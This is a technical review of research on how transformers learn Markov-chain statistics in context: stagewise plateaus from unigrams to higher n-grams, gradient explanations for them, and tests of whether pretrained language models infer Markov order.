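Transformers learn the statistics of Markov chains one order at a time. The loss stays almost level for a long stretch, drops suddenly, and levels off again near the loss of the next n-gram predictor. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in the study that introduced the task, and later work has tried to explain the plateaus.

### Even guesses, unigrams, bigrams

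Their main networks had two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each training sequence was 100 symbols long and came from a new order-1 chain with an alphabet of two or three symbols. The researchers drew the rows of each chain's transition matrix from the uniform Dirichlet prior. During training, they tracked how far the network's last prediction in each sequence was from a uniform guess, a prediction based on unigram frequencies, and one based on bigram frequencies.

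The network began with roughly even guesses. Its loss then fell quickly to the unigram level and hardly improved for a long time. During that period, its predictions were clearly closer to those of a unigram model than a bigram model. This reversed around the time of a second sudden drop in loss, after which the network came close to the ideal predictor. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, though the drops came at different times. One-layer networks were still at the unigram level after eight times as much training.

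Attention was spread evenly at first, but by the end of training the two layers had formed an induction head that averaged over all the matches.

The network learns unigram statistics before bigram statistics partly because attention spread evenly over the context already yields the symbol frequencies. The network then only has to learn to use these frequencies as its prediction, while bigrams require a change in both layers.

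Training on order-2 chains adds another stage. Edelman and colleagues trained networks with three heads per layer on sequences of 200 symbols. The networks' predictions progressed from uniform guesses to unigrams, bigrams and then trigrams, again with long plateaus and sudden drops in loss. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) shows the same pattern for order-3 chains, with plateaus at the losses of unigram, bigram, trigram and tetragram predictors.

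### Why the second drop is sudden

Edelman and colleagues explain the drop with a simplified model that has two trainable parts. A list v, which stands in for the first layer, gives a weight to each distance d. A table W, which stands in for the matching in the second layer, has one number for every pair of symbols. If the current symbol is x, the model's score for symbol i is

score(i) = sum over positions holding i, and over distances d, of v(d) × W(x, symbol d places before that position)

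If v is 1 at distance 1 and 0 elsewhere, and W is 1 for equal symbols and 0 otherwise, the score counts how often i has followed x. For the sequence 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 1, the score is 3 for both symbols. If instead v is 1 only at distance 0 and every entry of W is 1, the score counts how often i has appeared, which is 7 times for 1 and 5 times for 0.

The researchers calculated the first two steps of gradient descent on two-symbol chains, starting with all entries of v equal and all entries of W equal. In the first step, the entries of W that pair a symbol with itself grow about four times as much as the others, so the matching part moves towards the solution immediately.

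The same step gives v almost no useful information. For a sequence of t symbols, the weight at distance d grows in proportion to (t − d)(t − d + 1)/2, because fewer positions have an earlier symbol at longer distances. With 100 symbols, the weight on the previous symbol grows 98% as much as the weight on the current one. As long as W scores all symbols as equally good matches, it hardly matters which earlier symbol the model attends to. In the second step, W already scores equal symbols as better matches, and distance 1 gets the largest weight.

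The first layer therefore gets a useful signal only once the second is partly learned. If W barely changes early on, for instance because of a small learning rate, the model is left with a nearly uniform W and a v that favours the current symbol. This is close to the unigram solution, and Edelman and colleagues believe the same mechanism keeps transformers at the unigram stage.

The simplified model doesn't fully reproduce that stage, however, since it spent little or no time at the unigram level during training. The evidence that the second layer learns first was also less clear in transformers. Attention maps can't easily show which layer learns first, because a second layer with nearly final weights will still attend to the wrong places if the first layer gives it the wrong information.

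### A preference for odd distances

The calculation also predicts that the weights in v grow at distances 3, 5 and so on as well as at distance 1, although only distance 1 is useful in the finished circuit.

Two example chains illustrate why. One repeats the last symbol 80% of the time, and the other repeats it 20% of the time. In both, a symbol equals the one two places back 68% of the time, so matching at distance 2 favours a repeat, which helps in the first chain and hurts in the second. A symbol equals the one three places back 61% of the time in the first chain and 39% in the second, so matching at distance 3 favours the more likely next symbol in both, but more weakly than matching at distance 1.

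Edelman and colleagues found the same alternating pattern in transformers shortly before the second drop. In one two-symbol run, it was visible after 64,000 training sequences. This is good evidence for their account, because one would not expect the pattern from the finished circuit alone.

They also prove that two steps of gradient descent can take the simplified model to the bigram solution, but the training has to be arranged for it. The second step uses different data (chains that switch with nearly the same probability as they repeat) and erases what W learned in the first. In the proof, the second step, which teaches v the right distance, needs a learning rate about t times as large as the first. With a single learning rate, v would take longer to learn, which fits the long wait before the second drop. (The main text of the paper gives the two rates the other way round.)

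### Does the unigram stage delay learning?

To find out whether unigrams help or hinder, Edelman and colleagues varied how useful unigrams were in the training data. They used two-symbol chains and drew the chance of a 0 after a 0 at random. At one extreme, the chance of a 0 after a 1 was nearly the same, so unigrams were almost ideal. At the other extreme, the two chances added up to roughly one, so both symbols were about equally common and unigrams were nearly useless.

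Networks trained on data where unigrams don't help prediction learned much faster and had no long plateau. This was true even when they were tested on the original data, so easier test sequences don't explain the difference.

However, these data differ in more than how useful unigrams are. The table gives the average gain per symbol for predictors that know the exact frequencies, under the original prior and for chains in which both symbols are equally common.

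| Gain in bits per symbol | Original data | Useless unigrams |
|---|---|---|
| Unigrams over an even guess | 0.19 | 0 |
| Bigrams over unigrams | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Learning bigrams reduces the loss more than twice as much when unigrams are useless. The signal for the matching part is also cleaner. Edelman and colleagues calculate that the first step on such chains strengthens only the entries of W for equal symbols, whereas on the original data the other entries grow too. Either difference could speed up learning even if the unigram solution did not slow it.

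The experiment is therefore compatible with a delay but doesn't isolate its cause. The paper says that the unigram solution "may delay" the bigram solution. In a workshop abstract, Edelman and colleagues leave out the "may" and so claim more than this evidence supports. A better test would use chains in which unigrams are useless and the next symbol depends less on the last one, so that bigrams again gained only 0.12 bits. If networks still learned faster on those chains, the case for a delay would be much stronger.

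### Why training stalls at lower orders

Varre and colleagues analyze the plateaus using the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each change in the weights. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops changing the weights. They prove that the lower-order solutions are near-stationary, meaning the gradient there approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the attention gets sharper.

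This happens because errors cancel. Suppose a 1 follows 0 1 with probability 0.9 and follows 1 1 with probability 0.1. The two histories are then equally common, so the bigram prediction after a 1 is 0.5, which is 0.4 too low after 0 1 and 0.4 too high after 1 1. A network that ignores the older symbol makes the same prediction in both cases. A small change to one of its weights moves both predictions together, so the improvement in one case offsets the harm in the other.

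To escape, the network has to start using the older symbol. This requires two changes, and neither has any effect without the other. A head must copy the older symbol, and the second layer must use that head's output to compare older symbols. Edelman and colleagues found the same mutual dependence between v and W.

The theorem covers any order and any alphabet size, for a simplified two-layer network whose first-layer attention depends only on position. If c is the scale of the attention weights and T the sequence length, the size of the gradient is at most of the order of

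√c × (average squared error of the n-gram estimate) + T × √c × e^(−c)

The average squared error of an estimated frequency shrinks only like 1/T, not exponentially with T as Varre and colleagues write. If c grows in proportion to T, the whole bound falls like 1/√T. The gradient still vanishes in the limit, but much more slowly than they suggest. D'Angelo and colleagues found that trained networks give some attention to partial matches, so real heads are also less sharp than the theorem requires.

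A result about the gradient at certain points doesn't show whether training reaches them, how long it stays there, or where it goes next. It also doesn't explain why bigrams follow unigrams. On order-2 chains with independent rows, the symbol two places back is as informative as the last one, and Varre and colleagues extend their result, under further assumptions, to predictors that match only that older symbol.

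The researchers trained the simplified network, with two heads in the first layer, on order-2 chains with five symbols. At first, both heads attended evenly. During the bigram plateau, both attended to the previous symbol. Later, one head shifted its attention to the symbol two places back, and the network became a trigram predictor. A standard attention-only transformer developed in the same way.

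These sequences had only 32 symbols, so each of the 25 possible histories came up about 1.2 times on average. The staircase therefore also appears in sequences much shorter than the theorem assumes.

### Leaving the unigram plateau

Gibson and colleagues asked how training leaves the unigram plateau when every sequence comes from a new order-1 chain. They simplified the transformer so that two numbers controlled the transition to bigrams: δ, the extra attention the first layer gives the previous symbol, and β, the strength of the matching in the second layer. Both are zero on the plateau.

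A rough calculation suggests that the loss near the plateau depends only on the product β × δ. Neither number would then help while the other was zero, and making both negative would work as well as making both positive. Yet training consistently makes both positive. A more careful calculation reveals two weak biases in that direction:

- **Matching.** With even attention, each position in the first layer holds an average of the symbols so far. Right after an occurrence of the current symbol, that symbol is slightly over-represented in the average. Matching therefore has something to work with from the start, and β grows.
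- **Attention to the previous symbol.** Some symbols tend to repeat, so a random chain over ten symbols returns to a given symbol after two steps 10.8% of the time on average, instead of 10%. The symbol before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next symbol than an older one. The first layer's output also feeds directly into the prediction, and this makes δ grow.

The finished bigram circuit doesn't use the direct route from the first layer to the prediction. During the plateau, however, this route helps produce the unigram prediction and is the main driver of the first layer's early learning. The unigram stage is therefore only partly an obstacle, because the same route also helps the model learn the bigram solution.

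Gibson and colleagues tested this by resampling the second-to-last symbol of each sequence, which removes the direct bias on δ. With this change, β still grew linearly with training time, but δ grew quadratically, as expected if the first layer could learn only through the second. The account by Edelman and colleagues fits this altered case exactly, but in normal training a small direct bias also drives learning in the first layer. Once β and δ are both around one, the loss falls steeply, which is why the drop looks sudden.

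The theory also predicts how long the plateau lasts. When the loss covers only the last prediction, the plateau's length in training steps grows like N / log N for sequences of N symbols, so going from 256 to 1,024 symbols makes it about 3.2 times as long. The researchers confirmed this scaling in their reduced model and in a transformer without its first feed-forward part. They caution that more sophisticated optimisers and positional encodings have effects that the theory leaves out.

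### Proofs that training succeeds

Other work proves that training reaches the right solution, usually by controlling the training procedure. According to D'Angelo and Flammarion, Nichani and colleagues (2024) showed that gradient descent on order-1 chains produces an induction head that estimates the transition probabilities from the prompt. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) also studied higher orders. According to Varre and colleagues, Chen's group trained the network in three separate stages and started its heads on different earlier symbols. The heads therefore don't have to separate during training, and the staircase disappears.

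The order-1 proof in *What One Cannot, Two Can* also divides training into stages, with the first layer trained before the second. Edelman and colleagues derived the reverse order, but the results don't conflict, because the proof's training procedure fixes the order in advance. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) warns that freezing parts of a network, or initializing its heads so that they are decoupled, hides how the heads affect one another.

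The newer results rely less on such arrangements, but each covers only part of the process. Varre and colleagues cover every order but describe only the gradient at the plateaus. Gibson and colleagues describe how training escapes a plateau, but only for the step from unigrams to bigrams. Neither result proves that ordinary training takes a model from bigrams to trigrams.

### Learning low orders first and choosing them later

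A network that learns bigrams before trigrams seems to prefer simple explanations, and so does a trained network that uses bigrams on an order-1 prompt. These are different kinds of simplicity. Take the first nine symbols of sequence B, 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 0, with the counting predictors using add-one counts:

| Predictor | Chance of a 1 next |
|---|---|
| Even guess | 0.50 |
| Unigrams | 0.45 |
| Bigrams | 0.50 |
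| Trigrams | 0.67 |
| Bayes mixture of orders 1 and 2 | 0.58 |

As a network trained only on order-2 chains learns, its predictions match the first four rows in turn. If training succeeds, its prediction stays at 0.67, because every chain in its training data had order 2. A network trained on equal numbers of order-1 and order-2 chains should end at 0.58 instead, because these nine symbols favour order 1 by only 1.2 to 1. On a long order-1 prompt, it should shift almost entirely to bigram predictions.

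The sequence of stages depends on which weight changes reduce the loss at each point in training. A network at the bigram stage uses bigrams on every prompt, even those that need trigrams, so it isn't choosing an order. To choose one for each prompt, it needs a way to weigh the evidence, and training rewards this only when the data includes chains of several orders.

Networks trained on higher orders typically pass through a bigram stage, but the single-order networks of Deora and colleagues didn't return to bigram predictions on order-1 prompts. The bigram stage need not leave a separate bigram predictor behind. In the experiment by Varre and colleagues, one head kept copying the previous symbol, but as part of the trigram circuit.

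The reverse doesn't hold either. A program that calculates the Bayes mixture favours low orders on low-order prompts without any training at all.

The two kinds are easy to confuse if training stops early. A network trained on orders 1 and 3 that is still at the bigram stage will correctly use bigrams on order-1 prompts, so only order-3 prompts reveal that it hasn't yet learned to do anything else. A large share of order-1 sequences in training can prolong this stage.

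## Whether the findings hold for pretrained language models

The small networks in the earlier experiments learned to infer the order because doing so improved their predictions on the training data. Pretrained language models learn from text, which wasn't constructed as a mixture of Markov chains. They may still have learned a similar ability, since text contains patterns of many lengths. The small-model results show only that a transformer can infer the order and can learn to do so through next-token training, so they don't settle whether pretrained models have this ability.

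A direct test would repeat the nearest-reference procedure on a pretrained model, with sequences from chains of orders 1 and 3. The closest published tests each do part of this. One varies the order but scores generated text. Others read the next-symbol probabilities but use either order-1 chains alone or sources that mostly have no finite order.

### Continuing chains of different orders

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, used Markov chains of order 1, 2, 4 and 8 over the letters A, B and C, with prompts of 256 to 2,048 symbols. They told the models that a Markov process had produced the sequence, and asked them to work out the order of the process and continue the sequence. The main models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the last both with and without a reasoning stage.

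One score measured how much more probable the generated symbols were under the true transition table than under unigram frequencies. It was often positive up to order 4 but dropped sharply at order 8 for most models. A second score, which measured the distance between the rows of the true table and the frequencies in the generated text, also got worse at order 8. Longer prompts didn't reliably help.

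The apparent failure to infer high orders may reflect too little data in the prompt. An order-8 chain over three letters has 6,561 histories, and if they were equally common, each would occur about 0.3 times in a prompt of 2,048 symbols. Wang and colleagues answer that the information must be there, because a simple n-gram counter given only the same prompt stayed fairly stable at high orders. But when a history has occurred only once, the counter repeats what followed it, and a stretch copied from the prompt is a genuine sample of the chain. The counter can therefore do well on the first score without recovering the transition table.

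The second score rises with the order even for a perfect generator, because each history then occurs less often in the continuation. For example, if a row gives three symbols equal probability and its history occurs once, the score is 0.46 bits instead of zero. The comparison with the counter is therefore better evidence against the models than the rise in the score.

The models also did worse at high orders when the prompt contained the order and the transition probabilities, so at least part of the difficulty must come from following a large table symbol by symbol rather than from inferring it. We can't tell which order a model had inferred, because neither score compares the text with bigrams or trigrams.

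### Recognising dependence on the last move

In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the models read a game of rock-paper-scissors and had to identify each player's strategy from a list. Under sixteen of the strategies, moves were independent and had fixed frequencies. The other three were reactive, meaning that each move depended on the opponent's last one. Telling the two kinds apart resembles choosing between order 0 and order 1. The table shows the share of reactive players that four models recognised as reactive.

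| Model | 100 rounds | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, with reasoning | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek, without reasoning | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

A maximum-likelihood program identified every player correctly at every length. The evidence is overwhelming even in the shortest games. If a player always copies the opponent's last move and the opponent plays all three moves equally often, each round after the first gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of evidence for copying over uniformly random play, or about 157 bits after 100 rounds.

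The models mostly got worse with more data, although more data should make an ideal predictor more certain. This is the clearest sign in the study that they don't weigh the evidence as the Bayes mixture does, at least when they have to name the strategy. Predicting from a strategy is a different task. When the models had the true history of the game and only had to predict the next move, DeepSeek with reasoning was right 93.3% of the time and GPT-5 82.5%, while the other two were right a little over half the time.

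The task also leaves out the main difficulty of inferring a Markov order. The models already had a complete description of every strategy, so they had no extra rows to estimate for a reactive strategy, and it incurred no complexity penalty.

### Next-symbol probabilities

The other tests use a model's probabilities directly, as the small-model experiments do. In an appendix to *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and Tanaka tested Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on order-1 sequences written in the digits 0 to 9. The largest model's predictions (405 billion parameters) were closest to the true transition table, and the smallest model's (8 billion) were furthest from it. The researchers did not establish how the models arrived at their predictions.

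Two later studies use hidden Markov models, in which an order-1 chain moves between hidden states and each state produces a visible symbol according to its own probabilities. If each state always produces a different symbol, the visible sequence is an order-1 Markov chain. Otherwise it usually has no finite order, like the even process that Strelioff and colleagues studied. The two studies therefore cover sequences ranging from order 1 to no finite order, but they don't test orders 2 and 3 separately.

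In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen and Llama models on 234 hidden Markov sources, with alphabets of 2 to 64 symbols and prompts 4 to 2,048 symbols long. The models' accuracy approached that of a predictor that knew the true parameters, provided the source was fairly predictable and its hidden state soon stopped depending on its starting value.

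In one example with eight symbols, the bigram counter did best among n-gram counters up to tetragrams, although the source didn't have order 1. A prompt of 2,048 symbols gives about 256 observations for each bigram row but only 32 for each trigram row. Qwen2.5-7B did better than all the counters, so it wasn't simply reproducing raw bigram frequencies.

The 2025 study also reported that language models consistently beat Baum–Welch, the standard statistical method for fitting a hidden Markov model. That result may have had more to do with how the researchers ran Baum–Welch than with the models' ability. When they gave the method ten random restarts in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), it was accurate even on very short prompts, where language models needed more data.

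The 2026 study tested twelve open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 sources, using alphabets of 2, 4 or 8 symbols and prompts of up to 4,096 symbols. Qwen models came closest to the ideal. Llama and Gemma models had larger gaps on unpredictable sources, and OLMo models got markedly worse after about 1,000 symbols. No single algorithm matched the language models across all sources and prompt lengths.

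When the source produced only a constant string such as AAAA, most models failed to keep predicting the repeated symbol. With two symbols and a uniform prior, the add-one rule would give another A a probability of 99% after 100 A's. Dai and colleagues suspect that the failure is a side effect of training on natural language.

### What Qwen uses for its predictions

Dai and colleagues then looked inside Qwen3-1.7B. They ran it on one sequence, altered its internal values to match what a candidate algorithm would have computed from another sequence, and checked whether the prediction changed accordingly. They compared two kinds of source:

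- **The last symbol nearly suffices.** Inserting the bigram prediction steered the output almost as well as inserting the ideal predictor's estimate of the hidden state.
- **The predictor has to combine many noisy symbols.** Inserting the bigram prediction had practically no effect, but a predictor based on the last four symbols still worked.

A model that always used the last four symbols, and learned from the prompt to give the older ones little weight, could produce both results, so they don't establish that this model switches from bigrams to longer histories when it needs to. On the first kind of source, all the candidates eventually make nearly the same prediction, so inserting one has much the same effect as inserting another.

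The predictor that uses the last four symbols adds up a separate contribution from each position instead of counting 5-grams. With a four-symbol alphabet it has 64 weights, whereas a full order-4 table has 768 free parameters. Because it has fewer weights, it can learn from much shorter prompts and the penalty for using a longer history is smaller, so the calculations for full tables don't apply to it. But it can't represent a rule in which the effect of one symbol depends on another.

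Inserting the values shows that this kind of information can drive the model's output, but not that Qwen computes it by the proposed algorithm. The main experiments also cover just one fairly small model.

### GPT-4 and the first bit

Deora and colleagues tested the preference for simple explanations in GPT-4, a model from 2023, without using Markov chains. Each prompt contained strings of 5, 6 or 7 bits with their labels, followed by a new string to label. The simple rule copied the first bit, and the complex rule took the majority of three randomly chosen bits. For 10110, the simple rule gives 1, while the complex rule gives 0 if the chosen bits are the second, fourth and fifth.

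When both rules fitted all the examples but disagreed on the new string, GPT-4 mostly followed the simple rule. The researchers used 50 prompts per condition.

This is a preference between two rules, not an inference of Markov order. An order-3 table can reproduce any order-1 table, but a majority of three different bits can't reproduce the rule that copies the first bit. The odds also change differently with more data. Suppose an ideal predictor gives equal prior probability to the family of one-bit rules and the family of three-bit majorities. With five bits there are 5 one-bit rules and 10 majorities, so once the examples have eliminated all but one of each, the odds are 2 to 1 for the one-bit rule. With seven bits they are 5 to 1. Further examples that fit both rules don't change these odds, whereas the odds for order 1 in sequence B keep growing as the sequence gets longer.

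The simple rule always used the first bit, so GPT-4 may have preferred it because of the bit's position rather than the rule's simplicity. Testing the same rule on other bits would help distinguish these explanations.

In a second condition, the examples followed the majority rule, and GPT-4's answers agreed more with that rule. But Deora and colleagues chose only examples on which the two rules disagreed. Because the labels are binary, the correct label for every example, and for the new string, was the opposite of its first bit. GPT-4 could have answered correctly by reversing the first bit, without learning a majority rule. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that GPT-4 can switch to the complex rule when necessary.

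Nor can we tell whether GPT-4's preference comes from its training mixture, which isn't public.

### Heads that match longer histories

There is better evidence that language models have the attention circuits for counting longer histories. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) found "n-gram heads", induction heads that match more than one symbol, in transformers trained on strings from random artificial languages. They then built such heads by hand into models with 340 million parameters and trained the models on text. Perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, fell by up to 6.7%, or about 0.1 bits per token. This shows that the heads help models predict text, but not that ordinary training on text produces them.

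Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, looked for them in models already trained on text, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They built sequences by arranging fixed chunks of random tokens, such as abc, bca and cba, in random order. The token after b is c in the first two chunks but a in the third, so a head that averages over all the tokens that followed b will often be wrong.

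All three models learned to predict the sequences from the prompt. Some induction heads in later layers attended to what had followed b in the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers didn't distinguish the chunks. Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and severely impaired the largest. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, so this is causal evidence that the pretrained models rely on induction heads for this task.

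Saanum and colleagues also removed a head that attended to the previous token and came just before one of the selective induction heads. The induction head still found tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right kind of chunk.

They found similar behaviour in English. One passage about San Antonio and San Francisco ended with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San", where the deciding clue, the Alamo, is several words back. A selective head attended more to "Antonio", whereas an unselective one treated the two cities about equally.

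These heads can use more than the current token, but the experiment doesn't test whether a model stops using older tokens when they carry no information. Its "second-order" sequences also aren't order-2 Markov chains, because the next token depends on where the chunks begin as well as on the previous two tokens. After c b, the next token is a if both tokens belong to the chunk cba, but it is c if the c ended one chunk and the b began bca.

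### Why text resists the calculation

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a model that reads at most K tokens as a Markov chain whose states are the possible contents of its window. Every language model has an order in this sense, but that order describes the model rather than the text, and it doesn't tell us which statistics the model uses on a given prompt. For example, Deora and colleagues' small network had an order of several hundred by this definition, even while it was predicting from bigrams.

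Text has no known finite order. A model could reasonably use a short history at one point in a passage and a long one at another, so there might be no single order for an experimenter to recover.

The alphabet is also much larger. *Leveraging Conditional Mutual Information to Improve Large Language Model Fine-Tuning For Classification* (2025) gives GPT-3's vocabulary as 50,257 tokens. At that size, a full order-1 table would need about 2.5 billion numbers and an order-2 table about 127 trillion. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that only a small part of the possible token sequences is meaningful text. But even meaningful histories of more than a few tokens seldom recur exactly within one prompt. Soft matching could help by using partial matches.

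The uniform prior predicts poorly when the vocabulary is as large as a language model's. Suppose a history has occurred ten times and the same token followed every time. With three symbols, the add-one rule gives that token a probability of 11/13, or 85%. With GPT-3's vocabulary, it gives 11/50,267, or 0.02%. A language model needs a far more concentrated prior, which it has to learn from text.

Nobody can write down the prior that a pretrained language model learns, or calculate the Bayes mixture that depends on it. Text isn't labelled by order, and the makers of models such as GPT-5 don't disclose their training data. Akyürek and colleagues give an example of how strong the learned prior can be. A few pairs of English and Spanish sentences are enough to make a model translate, although they don't come close to specifying how translation works.

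A pretrained model that departs from the add-one mixture on a synthetic chain might be making sensible predictions under a different prior. An experimenter could still test which way its predictions shift. On sequences from order-1 chains with three symbols, the predictions of a model that infers the order should move away from add-one tetragrams and towards add-one bigrams while the prompt is short enough for the two to differ. On order-3 sequences, they should move the other way.
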